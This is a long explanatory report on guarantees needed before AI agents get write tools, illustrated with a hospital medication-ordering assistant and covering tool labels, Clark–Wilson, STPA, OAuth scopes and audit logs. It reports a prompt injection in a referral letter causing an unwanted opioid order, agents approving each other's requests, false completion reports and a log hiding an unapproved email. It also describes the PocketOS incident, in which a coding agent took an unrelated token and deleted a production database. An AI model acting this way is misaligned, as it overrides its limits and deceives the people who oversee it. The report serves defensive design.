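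Even an honest supplier can mislead a host, because "destructive" has a narrow meaning in the hints. Placing a medication order adds an entry and deletes nothing, so `destructiveHint` should arguably be false for `create_medication_order`. `openWorldHint` may also be false, because the EHR is a closed system. These labels would be accurate whether the order was for 500 mg or 5,000 mg. According to *When Neither Side Confirms* (2026), Codex CLI, OpenAI's coding agent, does not ask for approval of tools with both hints set to false. Kovalenko and Redchych use "destructive" more broadly, to include paying and contacting people, which is closer to what a hospital needs to know.

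### Sorting tools at registration

An organisation that does not want to rely on suppliers' hints can classify each tool itself at registration. *Agent-First Tool APIs* (Pan and Hou, 2026) gives every tool one of three modes. A read tool has no side effects, so an agent may call it freely. A write tool changes data within the caller's own area, and a commit tool has effects that are irreversible or extend beyond that area, such as publishing to every store in a chain. Commit tools always require a preview of the change and may require approval. Under this scheme, a tool that creates a pending order would be a write tool, and one that signs the order would be a commit tool.

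Three modes are easy to understand, but they put a permanent deletion in the same class as a reversible change to someone else's data. The mode is also set per tool, although the risk of a call often depends on its arguments. Pan and Hou therefore adjust a separate risk level at each call, raising it when the call affects more than ten records or cannot be undone, and lowering it when the call affects just one. They report using the design for 85 tools in a commercial business system.

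Shen proposes that registration should record two properties, idempotence and reversibility, and that each combination should determine the safeguard:

| | Reversible | Irreversible |
|---|---|---|
| Idempotent | Preserve a way to undo the call | Confirm once, and retry only under the recorded identity of the original call |
| Not idempotent | Preserve a way to undo the call | Require hard confirmation |

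The grid separates failures that Pan and Hou's modes combine. An agent that repeats a permanent deletion does no further damage, while one that repeats a payment pays twice. But the grid does not account for outside parties or severity. A drug order's place in the grid also depends on how quickly someone notices a mistake, because the order is reversible until the pharmacy dispenses the drug and irreversible once the patient takes it. Shen argues for the scheme but has not tested it.

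CapLite classifies a tool by the first verb of its name and the first verb of its description, so nobody has to fill in labels. If both are on a list of read verbs, such as "get", "search" or "list", the tool is read-only. If either is on a list of effect verbs, such as "send", "create" or "pay", it is a write tool. CapLite refuses to run any other tool. The gateway in the enterprise benchmark applies a similar rule to commands, but treats a command with an unfamiliar verb as a write instead of refusing to run it.

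At the hospital, CapLite's rule would correctly class `get_allergies` as a read and `create_medication_order` as a write, assuming their descriptions begin with similar verbs. It would probably block `draft_note`, because "draft" is on neither list. Blocking the tool is the fail-safe result, but it would prevent the agent from drafting a note that a doctor wanted.

Shen maintains that nobody can infer a tool's effects from its name, description or input schema. Xu and colleagues found that their verb rule agreed with separately assigned read and write labels on all 74 AgentDojo tools. The two positions conflict less than they seem to, because AgentDojo's tools have clear names and the test covered only the division between reads and writes, not idempotence or reversibility. The verb rule also assumes accurate documentation. "Query" is on CapLite's list of read verbs, so a raw SQL tool called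 `query_database` could be classified as read-only even though it can delete a table.

Kovalenko and Redchych label tools in more detail, as pure (a calculation that touches no stored data), read, write or destructive, with a separate flag for idempotence. Each tool also has a declared footprint, the records that it reads and writes. For a tool that moves a meeting, the footprint is that one calendar event, which the tool both reads and writes. Software can use footprints to check whether an agent read a record before changing it, or whether two calls could interfere with each other. The system is a training environment for small models, and its builders wrote the tools themselves, so every declaration is true by design. A footprint declared by an outside supplier would be another hint that might be wrong.

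Waghmare and Sufi instead grade each call by how hard it is to reverse:

- R0 has no effect, and the agent may act on its own.
- R1 is exactly restorable, and the agent may act and then notify someone.
- R2 allows compensation at a bounded cost, and the agent must ask or stay within an approved budget.
- R3 is hard to recover from, and the agent must ask each time.
- R4 is irreversible, and the agent must never act on its own authority.

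Any unrecognised call counts as R4 unless trusted annotations place it lower. Rules can also lower the class for particular arguments, such as a preview that saves nothing. Of the 536 tools in the draft registry, which come from 20 MCP servers, 62.1% have no effect, 21.5% have irreversible effects, and the other 16% or so fall in between.

The registry also gives a rough measure of how much MCP's hints leave out. Waghmare and Sufi converted the hints of 481 tools into their five classes, and the results differed from the registry for 118 tools. For 20 tools, the hints would have allowed a call without approval where the registry required it, and for 41 the hints were stricter. The hints cannot express R2 because none of them describes compensation.

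These comparisons do not show which side was right. When Sufi reviewed 148 tools, mostly by approving ratings that an AI system had proposed, only 75 ratings matched the registry and 67 were higher. Some differences depended on whether an outsider might have seen the change and who could reverse it. AI systems helped produce both the registry and the review, so the mismatch does not measure how often two people would disagree. It still suggests that a label can depend on unstated assumptions, which a hospital should have its reviewers write down.

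### How many tools are labelled, and how many write

Trofimov and Novikov carried out the largest census of MCP annotations. On 27 July 2026, they took a snapshot of the official registry and requested tool lists from all 9,234 servers that had a remote address, without running any tool. The 4,838 servers that returned tools listed 98,291 in total.

Servers set `destructiveHint` on 65.8% of these tools, but most of those were marked read-only, which makes the hint meaningless. The hint was applicable on only 12.9% of all tools, and only 3.1% were marked destructive. Clients should treat a larger share, at least 29%, as potentially destructive, because another 26.0% had no annotations and MCP's defaults assume that such tools may be destructive.

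One publisher supplied 45% of the tools and set all four hints on each tool. Excluding that publisher raises the share of tools with no annotations to 47.2% but barely changes the 12.9% and 3.1% figures.

*What a Random Draw from the MCP Registry Contains* looked at a different population, servers that users install and run on their own machines. Its author drew 400 at random and tried to start each one once. The 195 that started offered 2,766 tools, of which 58.8% had no annotations. The figure was 41.5% in a hand-picked set of well-known servers, so studies of popular servers make annotations look more common than they are. Every server in the random sample that offered tools annotated either all of them (72 servers) or none (122), so a host that relies on annotations will get none at all from some servers.

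*How are AI agents used?* (Stein, 2026) examined what tools do, which neither census did. It collected 177,436 tools from public code repositories and a server directory, and used a language model to sort them by their descriptions. Perception tools read data, reasoning tools analyse it, and action tools modify something external. Fourteen human experts agreed with the model's labels 81% of the time. "Action" is close to "write" but somewhat broader, since it includes logging in and running code in a sealed environment.

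Action tools made up 36.0% of the tools that Stein found but 64.8% of downloads. Their share of monthly downloads rose from 27% in November 2024 to 65% in February 2026, mainly because of tools that control a browser or a whole computer. Stein's employer, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), also published a blog post on the study, *How are AI Agents used?*, with a chart caption that gives the starting share as 24%. The 27% figure is the better one to cite because it appears in the paper's abstract, results and conclusion.

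### Why the usage figures disagree

Company figures for actual calls are very different from Stein's download figures. Composio's *Agents @ Work* (2026) reports on a sample of traffic through the company's service, which connects agents to other firms' apps. In the week before 18 November 2026, 93% of actions were reads, 2.6% created something, 2.6% updated something and 2.0% deleted something. Atlassian, which makes the work tracker Jira, reports that nearly a third of the calls to its MCP server are writes. At more than five million calls each working day, that comes to roughly 1.6 million writes a day.

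Part of the gap comes from counting different things. Suppose the hospital assistant's `draft_note` tool saves to the EHR. Two of the assistant's four tools can then write, so write tools are 50% of the listed tools. When the doctor told it to start amoxicillin, it made two lookups and placed one order, so writes were 33% of the calls. That instruction still changed the chart, as would any other that ended in an order. If an agent made ten lookups before each order, writes would be a much smaller share of its calls, but it would place just as many orders.

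Stein had download figures for 3,854 of the 19,388 servers and treated each download, or installation, as one use of every tool on the server. If a browser-control server has many tools for clicking and typing, each installation adds all of them to the action total, even if the agent then only reads web pages. Remote servers need no download, so their use is not counted. Stein cautions that the data may mostly show what developers are trying out.

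Counts of listed tools measure supply, not use. Cohere's *Automation's Early Footprint* (2026) gathered 696,291 tools from seven public directories and classified only 2.6% as carrying out a recognised work task from start to finish. The rest may still be harmful, because a tool that handles one step of a job can still write. The directories also leave out tools that companies build for their own systems, which would probably include a hospital's ordering tool.

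The ratio of reads to writes also varies with the kind of work. Composio reports 1.8 reads per write in customer support, 7 in commerce and finance, 44 in email and 108 in calendars. Much of its traffic goes to communication apps, which lowers its overall share of writes. But even for task-management apps, the category nearest to Jira, Composio reports 22 reads per write, while Atlassian's figure implies about two. The companies may define an action differently, since Composio counts each request to an app and a single tool call can send several. Neither publishes enough detail to confirm this. Neither reports on health records either, so a hospital would have to count its own assistant's calls to learn how often it writes.

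## The guarantees to demand before a write tool is registered

Even if few of an agent's tool calls are writes, one wrong order can harm a hospital patient. Once `create_medication_order` is live, the model decides when to request it, and the first bad call may be irreversible.

Some safeguards only work if they are in place before the first call. A log that starts in March won't include what the assistant ordered in February, and nobody can restore a chart to a state that no system saved. If the EHR relies on a unique number to recognise a repeated order, the host has to send one with every order from the start.

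Registration is a natural deadline for these guarantees because it is the last time staff judge the tool as a whole rather than call by call. Sharma and Shah propose that a tool's definition include its usage limits, the checks that must come first, the expected results and the events to log, as well as its inputs. Staff can still try an unfinished tool on a test copy of the EHR with dummy patients, but the deadline applies to any host that can reach real charts.

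### The Clark–Wilson model

A good starting point is a set of rules for commercial data that David Clark of MIT and David Wilson of the accounting firm Ernst & Whinney published in 1987. Until then, computer security research had dealt mostly with military secrets, and so with who may read data. Clark and Wilson argued that businesses care more about who may change data and how. Their paper prompted a workshop that October on how to define integrity, recorded in NIST's *Report of the Invitational Workshop on Integrity Policy in Computer Information Systems*.

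In the Clark–Wilson model, protected data may change only through procedures that someone has certified to take it from one valid state to another. A permission is a triple made up of a user, a procedure and the data that the procedure may touch for that user. Nobody has a general right to edit. The model's nine rules come down to eight requirements, which apply to the hospital's ordering tool as follows:

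| Clark–Wilson requirement | For `create_medication_order` |
|---|---|
| Staff can test whether the data is valid | A report finds orders with an impossible dose or no prescriber |
| Only certified procedures change the data | Orders enter a chart only through the certified ordering function |
| Permissions are user–procedure–data triples | This doctor may use this tool on the charts of this doctor's patients |
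| The triples keep duties separate | Whoever places an order cannot also approve it for dispensing |
| The system authenticates each user | The EHR knows which doctor is behind the call |
| Every procedure writes to an append-only log | Staff can reconstruct each order from the log |
| A procedure turns untrusted input into valid data or rejects it | The function refuses an order for 5,000 mg |
| Only certifiers change the permissions, and they cannot run what they certify | The agent cannot edit the lists, and the tool's reviewer cannot order with it |

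Most of this fits agents well. The rule on untrusted input fits best, because the hospital can treat everything the model writes as untrusted. The ordering function then has to handle any arguments and cannot rely on the model to pick a sensible dose. The rule on certified procedures rules out a shell or raw SQL tool that could reach the same charts.

Wei and Xiong (2026), in *Access Control for Agentic AI*, propose a modern form of certification that they call an effect contract. The contract lists every effect that a call could have, and the service's operator or an authorised auditor signs it for one version of the tool. Let *E*(*c*) be the actual effects of a call *c*, *K*(*c*) the effects in its contract, and *G* the effects that the current task permits. If the contract is accurate, and an enforcement point runs only calls whose contracts fit within *G*, then

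*E*(*c*) ⊆ *K*(*c*) ⊆ *G*,

and no call can have an effect that the task does not permit. A call without a known contract does not run, so the contract has to exist before the tool's first use. The difficulty lies in the first inclusion. For an outside supplier's tool, a reviewer may have to piece the contract together from documentation and observed behaviour, and a mistake in it breaks the guarantee without any warning. Wei and Xiong have not yet measured how the model performs in deployment.

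The Clark–Wilson model fits agents least well in its assumption that a user who runs a procedure means to run it. That was reasonable for a clerk. A doctor who picks a drug and submits the order has shown an intention, but an agent's call shows only that a model produced some text. Suppose a sentence planted in a referral letter leads the assistant to order a normal dose of an opioid for one of the doctor's own patients, though nobody wanted the order. The system still follows every rule. The call matches a permitted triple, the dose passes the input check, the log records the order, and the pharmacist sees an ordinary prescription.

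The hospital cannot easily fix this by tracing the source of each value in the order. *Kairos* (2026) explains that a monitor outside the model cannot observe how the model combined the doctor's message with the letter, so the system has to re-establish at the boundary which values can be trusted. Otherwise, it would have to treat everything the model writes after reading untrusted text as untrusted, which would cover much of the model's output.

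Separation of duties is also weaker among agents. It works for people partly because two employees seldom make the same mistake, but two agents may run on the same model and read the same input. *Separation of Duties for Privileged LLM Agents* (Jing, 2026) cites an industry warning that agents can defeat the rule by approving one another's requests. *Agentic Architecture of Information Systems. The AAM/5C Model* (2026) therefore limits agents to proposing actions, and a deterministic policy engine decides on them. Two people must sign the engine's policies, and agents have no write access to those policies.

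Medication orders raise two smaller problems. First, *Commercial Security* notes in its account of the model that an auditor can compare a stock list with the goods on the shelves, or a ledger with the cash. An auditor has nothing similar to compare an order with, because the order should match the doctor's intention. Second, if the host sends an order twice because the first reply went missing, each copy is valid on its own.

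### From a hazard to a requirement

Clark and Wilson's rules are the same for every tool, whereas hazard analysis starts from the harm a particular system could do. One such method, System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), is widely used in aviation. Its premise is that accidents often happen even when every component works as designed, so analysts study the commands that parts of a system give one another as well as broken parts.

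Leveson and Thomas's *STPA Handbook* (2018) defines a loss as the loss of anything that stakeholders value and find unacceptable to lose, such as a life or private information. A hazard is a system state that will lead to a loss under worst-case conditions. An unsafe control action is a command that leads to a hazard in a particular context. The context matters because engineers would never include a command that was always unsafe.

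A command can be unsafe in four ways, and three of them apply directly to the ordering tool. The assistant might fail to place an order the patient needs, place one it should not, or place one at the wrong time, such as before the allergy check. The fourth, stopping too soon or continuing too long, applies to continuous actions such as an infusion.

*Towards Verifiably Safe Tool Use for LLM Agents* (Doshi, Hong et al., 2026) adapts STPA to agents' tools. In its example, a calendar agent can list events, change them and send email. A user books an appointment to treat a sexually transmitted disease, and it clashes with a work meeting. The agent moves the meeting and emails a colleague an explanation that reveals the appointment. No attacker is involved and each tool works correctly, so testing the tools one by one would miss the problem.

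The procedure begins with the stakeholders and what each of them values. At the hospital, a patient values treatment that does no harm, so one loss is injury from a drug. An active order for a drug to which the patient is allergic is a hazard that could cause this loss. The assistant would create this hazard by ordering amoxicillin for someone allergic to penicillin.

The analysts then ask how that could happen. The assistant may never have called `get_allergies`, the model may have taken an empty reply from a failed lookup to mean "no allergies", or the chart may be incomplete. *Towards trustworthy agentic AI* (2026) lists incomplete charts and unsafe order entry among the risks of clinical agents. No check on the order can catch an allergy missing from the chart, so an incomplete chart needs its own requirement.

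For the other causes, Thomas (2020), in *STPA Introduction*, supplies a template: a controller shall not give a certain command under a certain condition. Filled in for the hospital, it becomes:

> The assistant shall not order a drug when the patient's allergy list includes that drug or a related one, or when the list is unavailable.

If this sentence appears only in the model's instructions, the model may not follow it. Doshi and colleagues therefore turn each requirement into a specification that software can check, and have something other than the agent enforce it. Here, the EHR could read the allergy list itself whenever an order arrives, and refuse the order if it finds a match or cannot read the list. A weaker version would have the host require a successful `get_allergies` call before each order. That would prove that the model received the list, but not that it used it.

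Doshi and colleagues sort specifications into actions to block, require, allow without asking, or allow only if a user confirms. A prescription that clearly conflicts with a recorded penicillin allergy should be blocked. A vague entry such as "rash after antibiotics as a child" is better handled by asking the doctor. Doshi and colleagues checked the calendar rules in Alloy, a language for modelling designs, and found that the rules prevented the leak while still letting the agent reschedule events, though they tested only the design and not a working system.

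A full analysis can produce far more requirements than anyone can review. Hong, She and colleagues (2026) ran an automated form of STPA on a health-record agent in *Don't Make Models Guess Security and Safety* and got 5,138 candidate requirements. They took a small sample, merged the overlapping ones, and added 50 rules that a language model had written directly. Of the 57 rules in scope, ordinary code could enforce 34. Ten of those 34 needed medical knowledge that the team lacked, such as the right dosage units for each drug, so a hospital would need its pharmacists to help write the checks.

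*Who Analyses the Analyser?* (2026) applies STPA to an AI tool that carries out hazard analyses. The hazards include unlogged model calls and reports issued with unresolved errors. Each resulting safety rule for the software around the model is enforced at a specific place in the code. It is useful to check whether the same is true of each guarantee on a hospital's list.

### The six guarantees

Clark and Wilson's rules supply four of the guarantees below. The second and fifth fill the gaps that planted instructions and repeated orders exposed.

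1. Bounded authority: the agent can change only the records, and only in the ways, that the user and the current task permit.
2. Trustworthy instructions: each write traces back to someone entitled to ask for it, and not to text that the agent happened to read.
3. A check on every call: code outside the model tests each write against the rules and current data, and refuses it if the test cannot run.
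4. Human approval where needed: a person accepts the exact action before it runs if a mistake would be serious or hard to reverse.
5. Safe retry and undo: a repeated request does not act twice, and staff have a tested way to reverse a mistake or limit its effects.
6. An independent record: a log that the agent cannot alter shows who asked for the write, what the system decided and what changed.

Parts of this list already have wide support. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), whose contributors include AI developers and government bodies, lists task-limited permissions and fresh authorisation for each action as examples of good practice.

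The host has to provide the second guarantee, because the EHR has no access to the conversation. The host can also limit the agent's authority, check its calls and ask for approval, but a script with a stray access token bypasses these controls. Only the EHR can apply limits, checks and signatures to every write to the chart. It also has the current data, whereas the host may be using an allergy list it fetched ten minutes ago.

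Safe retry and undo depend mostly on the system of record. The host can attach the same number to both copies of a repeated order, but the EHR has to recognise the number and ignore the second copy. *Context-to-Execution Integrity for LLM Agents* (2026) describes a host-side gate that traces each field of an action to its source, but acknowledges that the gate cannot by itself ensure that an outside effect happens exactly once. The monitor in *Agenra* (2026) counts a permitted call against the agent's quota even if the outcome is unknown, and it rolls nothing back.

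The record needs data from both systems, since the host holds the doctor's request and the EHR holds the resulting change. The agent's own account is no substitute. *Agent Safety Should Be a Runtime Contract* (Ng, Han and colleagues, 2026) bases its argument partly on an audit of 31 undisputed cases of false completion, in which an agent reports work as done when it is not. Logs can also lose entries. Jing's log lost 9.66% of its entries when two processes wrote to it at once, and 31.32% with eight. A hospital also has to limit what the log copies from charts. *Understanding and Evaluating Claw-like Agent Security Through a Computer-Systems Lens* (2026) recommends redacting sensitive material before storing it.

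If the EHR cannot recognise repeated orders or keep earlier versions of a chart, changes to the host will not make up for the missing capability. The hospital can then register a weaker tool, such as one that only creates pending orders, or leave ordering to doctors. Doshi and colleagues accept that some high-stakes settings may call for very limited autonomy or no agent at all.

### Objections to the list

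One alternative is to run the agent in a sandbox, an isolated environment that restricts what its programs can reach, and drop most of the other checks. Jing's measurements give this approach some support. On a benchmark of 313 cases, mostly dangerous commands and attacks on one computer, adding a sandbox to an otherwise identical system cut successful attacks from 30.8% to 7.7%. But other controls had already cut the rate from 98.3% to 30.8%, and the complete system refused 11.1% of legitimate tasks.

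A sandbox closes routes that the agent should not use, but the ordering tool needs an open route to the EHR, and a wrong order takes the same route as a right one. *Agentic AI Containment Architecture for Security Hardening* (2026) places sandboxing in one of four layers of defence and calls for all four in production systems, though this is a proposal, not a measured result. Showing that a sandbox makes the other checks unnecessary would require testing harmful writes made through a permitted tool and finding that the sandbox stops those too.

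The complaint that a fixed list delays useful tools without proof of benefit is harder to answer. Nobody seems to have compared accident rates between organisations that demanded all six guarantees and those that did not. Waiting can also harm patients if doctors keep entering orders by hand and making mistakes.

Most of the available evidence is about coded checks. When Hong and colleagues added them to a health-record agent, the share of tasks completed rose from 59% to 67%, possibly because the model could see from the refusals what to fix. A version with only two general-purpose web tools and no checks completed 64%, so the gain may be smaller than it looks. The experiment also left out the work of connecting a real EHR and the time doctors spend on approvals.

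Critics would have to show that releasing a tool early does more good than harm, over enough writes to include rare accidents. Their case is strongest for a tool like `draft_note`, where most mistakes do little harm, and a hospital could reasonably demand less of it. Supporters of the list have to show that each guarantee works in the system as built. Jing's benchmark exposed four implementation defects that design review had missed.

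Better models still need guarantees, although they break fewer rules. On airline customer-service tasks, Hong and colleagues found that moving from GPT-4o to GPT-5 cut the share of runs with a violation from 52% to 20%, and today's models may well do better. But when Jing told three models, including Claude Opus 5, to require explicit approval before any dangerous action, together they still permitted 78.1% of the dangerous operations.

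A hospital that relied on the model would need to know how often it fails. If an assistant places 1,000 orders a day and gets one in 10,000 wrong, a wrong order enters a chart every ten days on average. To show with 95% confidence that the error rate is no higher than that, a tester would need about 30,000 representative orders without a mistake. Even that result would be little evidence of how the model would handle attackers, who search for inputs on which it fails. The hospital would also have to repeat the test for each new model because, as Shen observes, an agent can get worse after an upgrade even if its tools and records stay the same.

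Some guarantees have little to do with the model's quality. If the network drops the EHR's reply, even a perfect model cannot determine whether the order went through unless the EHR provides a way to check.

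## Whose authority a write carries

The language model has no account in the EHR. When the hospital's assistant places an order, the host attaches a credential, such as a doctor's login session or an access token, and the EHR applies that credential's permissions. The credential therefore determines which charts the assistant can change and whose name appears beside the order.

### Three arrangements

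The easiest arrangement is to let the assistant use the doctor's full login. It can then write whatever the doctor can, including orders for patients who have nothing to do with the conversation. The EHR records each order as the doctor's own, so if one is wrong, the log doesn't show whether the doctor or the assistant placed it. WorkOS's *OAuth's On-Behalf-Of flow for AI agents* (2026) points out that the audit trail looks the same whether the request came from a script, an agent or someone with a stolen session.

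The hospital could instead give the assistant one service account to use for everybody. The account would need enough permissions for the assistant's most senior user, so the assistant could order drugs at a billing clerk's request unless the host prevents it. The log would show that the assistant placed the order, but not who asked for it. Service accounts do suit programs that no individual directs, such as one that monitors laboratory results and raises alerts.

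The safest arrangement gives the assistant its own identity and has each doctor delegate part of their authority to it. Let *U* be the writes that the doctor may make, *S* the writes that the doctor has delegated, and *A* the writes that the hospital allows the assistant to make for anyone. The assistant can then make only the writes in

*U* ∩ *S* ∩ *A*.

A doctor who may not prescribe opioids cannot lend the assistant that right, and a senior doctor can keep most rights back.

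| Arrangement | What the assistant could write | What the EHR's log would show |
|---|---|---|
| Doctor's full login | Anything the doctor could | The doctor |
| Shared service account | Anything the account permits, whoever is asking | The assistant |
| Own identity, acting for the doctor | Only writes in *U* ∩ *S* ∩ *A* | The doctor and the assistant |

*AI Agent Authentication and Authorization* (IETF, 2026), an Internet Engineering Task Force draft that a working group has since adopted, supports this kind of delegation. Under the draft, authorisation decisions should take the user's identity into account, and the audit trail should record it.

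A separate identity also lets the hospital restrict or switch off the assistant without locking out any doctors. Google Cloud, for example, lets administrators write deny rules that apply to one application's client identifier.

### The confused deputy

Broad authority can cause damage even if nobody steals it. *The Confused Deputy* (Hardy, 1988) describes a compiler at Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers. The compiler could write any file in its own directory because it saved usage statistics there, but the directory also held the company's billing records. Users could name a file to receive the compiler's debugging output, and one user named the billing file. The operating system checked the compiler's permission, not the user's, so the compiler overwrote the billing records.

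Hardy calls the compiler a confused deputy because it acted with authority from two sources, its user and its own licence, and could not specify which one it was using for a particular write. Checking for the billing file's name would have left other sensitive files exposed. Tymshare added a way for programs to switch between the two authorities, but some programs soon needed more than two. The rule for opening a file eventually contained fourteen "and"s and "or"s.

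An assistant with a broad token is in the same position. Suppose it uses a service account that can order drugs for any patient, and a nurse without prescribing rights asks it to start someone on amoxicillin. The EHR accepts the order because the service account is allowed to place it. The nurse has now used the assistant to order a drug that the EHR would not have let the nurse order directly. The nurse may have meant no harm, but outsiders can exploit the same gap by planting instructions in documents the assistant reads.

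The problem is harder with agents than with the compiler. The compiler opened files at known points in its code, so a programmer could attach the right authority to each one. A model generates its requests from everything in the conversation. If it also had to name the authority behind each request, it could name the wrong one, so the host has to choose the credential.

Hardy's solution was a capability system. The user would have had to give the compiler a capability for the output file, and a user with no right to change the billing file would not have had one for it. The hospital can do something similar if the host obtains a token when the doctor opens a chart. If that token works only for that patient and within that doctor's rights, the nurse's request fails, and so does an order for the wrong patient.

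### Delegation step by step

OAuth is the usual standard for issuing such tokens. It lets a person authorise a program to use another service on their behalf without giving the program a password. The permissions are called scopes, and an authorisation server issues an access token that carries them. Model Context Protocol's *Authorization* (2026) applies OAuth to remote MCP servers. For the hospital's assistant, the process would go roughly as follows:

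1. The client calls the EHR's MCP server without a token. The server refuses and tells the client where to find its authorisation details. As WorkOS explains, the refusal should also name the scope that the operation needs.
2. The client sends the doctor to the authorisation server, along with the scopes it wants and the address of the server it wants to use.
3. The doctor logs in there and accepts or declines the request.
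4. The authorisation server issues a token that lists the granted scopes and names the EHR's MCP server as its intended recipient.
5. The client attaches the token to each call, and the server checks the recipient, the expiry time and the scopes before it runs the tool.

The check on the recipient stops one server from reusing a token at another. Suppose the assistant also connects to a server that lists the drugs the pharmacy stocks. If the EHR accepted any valid hospital token, whoever ran the drug-list server could use the token it received to place orders. Descope, a company that sells login software, notes that MCP servers must reject tokens that do not name them. According to Tigera's *MCP’s Auth Hardening*, MCP moved to tokens for one specific server in the June 2025 revision. The July 2026 revision also addresses an attack that tricks a client that deals with many authorisation servers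 into attributing a response to the wrong one.

Dissanayaka (2026) writes in *The Anatomy of MCP Authorization* that the July revision turned lessons from confused-deputy failures into firm requirements. The Agentic AI Foundation adds that OAuth deployments had used the underlying ideas for years.

One of those ideas is to ask for more authority only when the work requires it. Model Context Protocol (2025) added this as "incremental scope consent". The assistant could start each session with permission only to read. The first time the model tries to place an order, the server rejects the request and identifies the missing scope, and the client prompts the doctor to grant it. Most sessions might then never include permission to place orders. But once granted, the scope also covers later orders until the token expires, so incremental consent does not require the doctor to approve each order.

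Authorisation is optional in MCP, so none of this applies unless the hospital sets it up. Servers that run on the user's own machine and exchange messages with the host directly should not use the OAuth process. They take their credentials from their environment, often an API key, a secret string that identifies the caller to a service. If someone puts a powerful key there, the assistant gets all the access that key grants without a consent screen.

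### A scope that can read medications but not order them

For health records, HL7's *SMART App Launch* defines the scopes. HL7 is the organisation that publishes FHIR, and SMART on FHIR is its method for letting apps connect to an EHR. Each scope has three parts: whose data it covers, which type of record, and which operations it allows. The prefix `patient/` covers the one patient in context, `user/` covers everything the user can access, and `system/` is for programs that run without a user. The operations are create (`c`), read (`r`), update (`u`), delete (`d`) and search (`s`), and their letters always appear in that order.

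FHIR stores medication orders as records of the type `MedicationRequest`. This scope string lets the assistant look up one patient's medications and allergies, but not order anything:

```
patient/MedicationRequest.rs patient/AllergyIntolerance.rs
```

To place orders, the assistant would also need `patient/MedicationRequest.c`. That scope does not let it read, change or delete existing orders. With `user/MedicationRequest.c`, it could create orders for every patient the doctor can prescribe for, which would bring back the risk of writing in the wrong chart.

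Developers can easily request more access than they need. In the older version of SMART, an app could request only `.read` or `.write`, and the current version treats `.write` as `.cud`. An assistant that used the old scope to place orders could also delete them. A wildcard such as `patient/*.cruds` covers every type of record, including types that the EHR adds later. One of HL7's own examples gives that scope for reading all the data about a patient, but it also permits every kind of write, and `patient/*.rs` would be enough.

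The scope a client requests also affects how long its access lasts. A client with `offline_access` can keep obtaining new tokens after the user goes offline, whereas `online_access` works only while the user remains online. An assistant that orders drugs on a doctor's behalf has little reason to request `offline_access`.

Scopes can never exceed the user's permissions, so an EHR may reject a write that the scope appears to allow. Searches can fail less visibly, because an EHR may return a normal response that leaves out entries the user is not entitled to see. An assistant could then mistake a filtered allergy list for a complete one.

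SMART scopes are also too coarse to make an order safe. Someone who wants an app to add blood pressure readings has to grant `patient/Observation.c`, which also lets it add other observations. Developers can narrow a scope with search terms, for example to laboratory results, though HL7 still considers some of the more complex filters experimental. The basic create scope for medication orders allows an order for 5,000 mg of amoxicillin as well as one for 500 mg, so another check has to catch the wrong dose.

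### Keeping credentials away from the model

A carefully scoped token does little to limit an agent that can find a more powerful one. *Caging the Agents* (Maiti, 2026) reports on nine agents at a healthcare technology company. An audit found 12 API keys in one agent's shell start-up file. Another agent kept all its stored credentials in a file that any process on the machine could read.

Maiti's remedy is a credential proxy, a separate program that runs beside the agent and holds its keys. The agent sends the proxy a request without a key. The proxy checks that the destination is on an approved list, adds the key, forwards the request and returns the reply. The model never receives the key, so it cannot repeat the key in a message or pass it to another tool.

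Maiti claims that the proxy eliminates this whole class of credential exposure. The proxy takes the keys out of the agent's reach, but someone who gains control of the agent can still send requests through it. Maiti's proxy limits the destination, rate and size of requests, and a request that orders an overdose could meet all three limits. A hospital should therefore also give the proxy a token with narrow permissions. It also has to remove any old keys from the agent's machine and block routes to the EHR that bypass the proxy.

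### Two incidents

PocketOS, a small company that makes software for car rental businesses, lost its production database on 24 April 2026. Its founder, Crane, describes the loss in detail in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*. The agent, the coding tool Cursor running Claude Opus 4.6, was working in staging, the company's test environment. When it ran into mismatched credentials, it decided to fix the problem by deleting a storage volume at Railway, the company's hosting provider.

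The agent searched for a token and found one in a file unrelated to its task. Crane had created the token to add and remove web domains, but it could also delete storage. A single request deleted the volume that held the production database and the backups stored with it. OECD's *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026) records a 30-hour outage. Crane restored a three-month-old backup and spent a day helping customers reconstruct their bookings from payment histories, calendars and emails. Railway later recovered the data, as Tom's Hardware also reported.

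Crane and Railway disagree about whether a narrower token was available. Crane writes that every Railway token had full power. In *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, Railway's Abdelwahab writes that customers could already limit tokens to a workspace, a project or a single environment, but the token-creation page did not make the choice obvious. Railway's *Undoable volume deletes* (2026) confirms that the agent used a long-lived token with access to the whole account.

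A token limited to staging should have stopped the deletion, because the database was in production. But Crane needed the token to manage domains, probably on live services. Apart from OAuth, the narrower options Abdelwahab lists restrict where a token works, not what it can do there, so a production token created for domain work might still have been able to delete the database. Limiting the token's operations to changing domains would fit this case best. SMART provides that kind of limit with separate letters for create and delete. A credential proxy would also have helped if it had left no token on the machine for the agent to find.

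Written instructions did not stop the agent. Crane says the project's rules and Cursor's own both warned against destructive actions. Railway has since made deletions through this interface reversible for 48 hours, which limits the damage from a mistake but leaves the token's authority unchanged.

An AWS outage in December 2025 involved an agent working with a person's permissions. The outage affected AWS Cost Explorer, a tool for tracking spending, in one region. The Decoder, summarising the Financial Times, reports that the company's AI tools had the same permissions as human operators and needed no peer review. The evidence about the cause is weaker than in the PocketOS case. Amazon denies that AI was at fault and blames a misconfigured role. It told The Stack that the engineer's role had "broader permissions than expected".

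Fortune (2026) reports that internal Amazon documents cited AI-assisted changes as a factor in a series of incidents, and that someone later removed the reference. Whichever account of the December outage is right, the agent would probably have done less damage if it had had its own role, with fewer permissions than the engineer. Amazon responded with several safeguards, including mandatory peer review for production access.

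### Reconstructing who wrote what

After a bad write, investigators need to know whether the agent made it and on whose authority. They cannot determine this from the agent's own log, even if every entry is true. *Auditable Claims about AI Agents* (Zhao, 2026) shows this with a constructed example.

A firm requires a person to approve each external email that its agent sends. The agent sends *a*, *b* and *c*, although a person approved only *a* and *b*, so the firm has broken its rule. The agent's log lists only *a* and *b*. If the agent had sent only those two, the firm would have followed its rule, but the log would be identical. An auditor who has only the log cannot tell which case is real, so the only correct verdict is "undecidable".

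A signature shows which party wrote a log's entries. A hash chain, in which each entry includes a digital fingerprint of the previous one, can reveal later edits if an outside party holds a recent fingerprint to compare. Neither can reveal an entry that the agent never wrote. Zhao cites an experiment in which researchers planted 28 omissions and fabrications in the log that an agent's software kept about itself. A hash chain flagged none of them, while a log kept outside that software flagged all 28.

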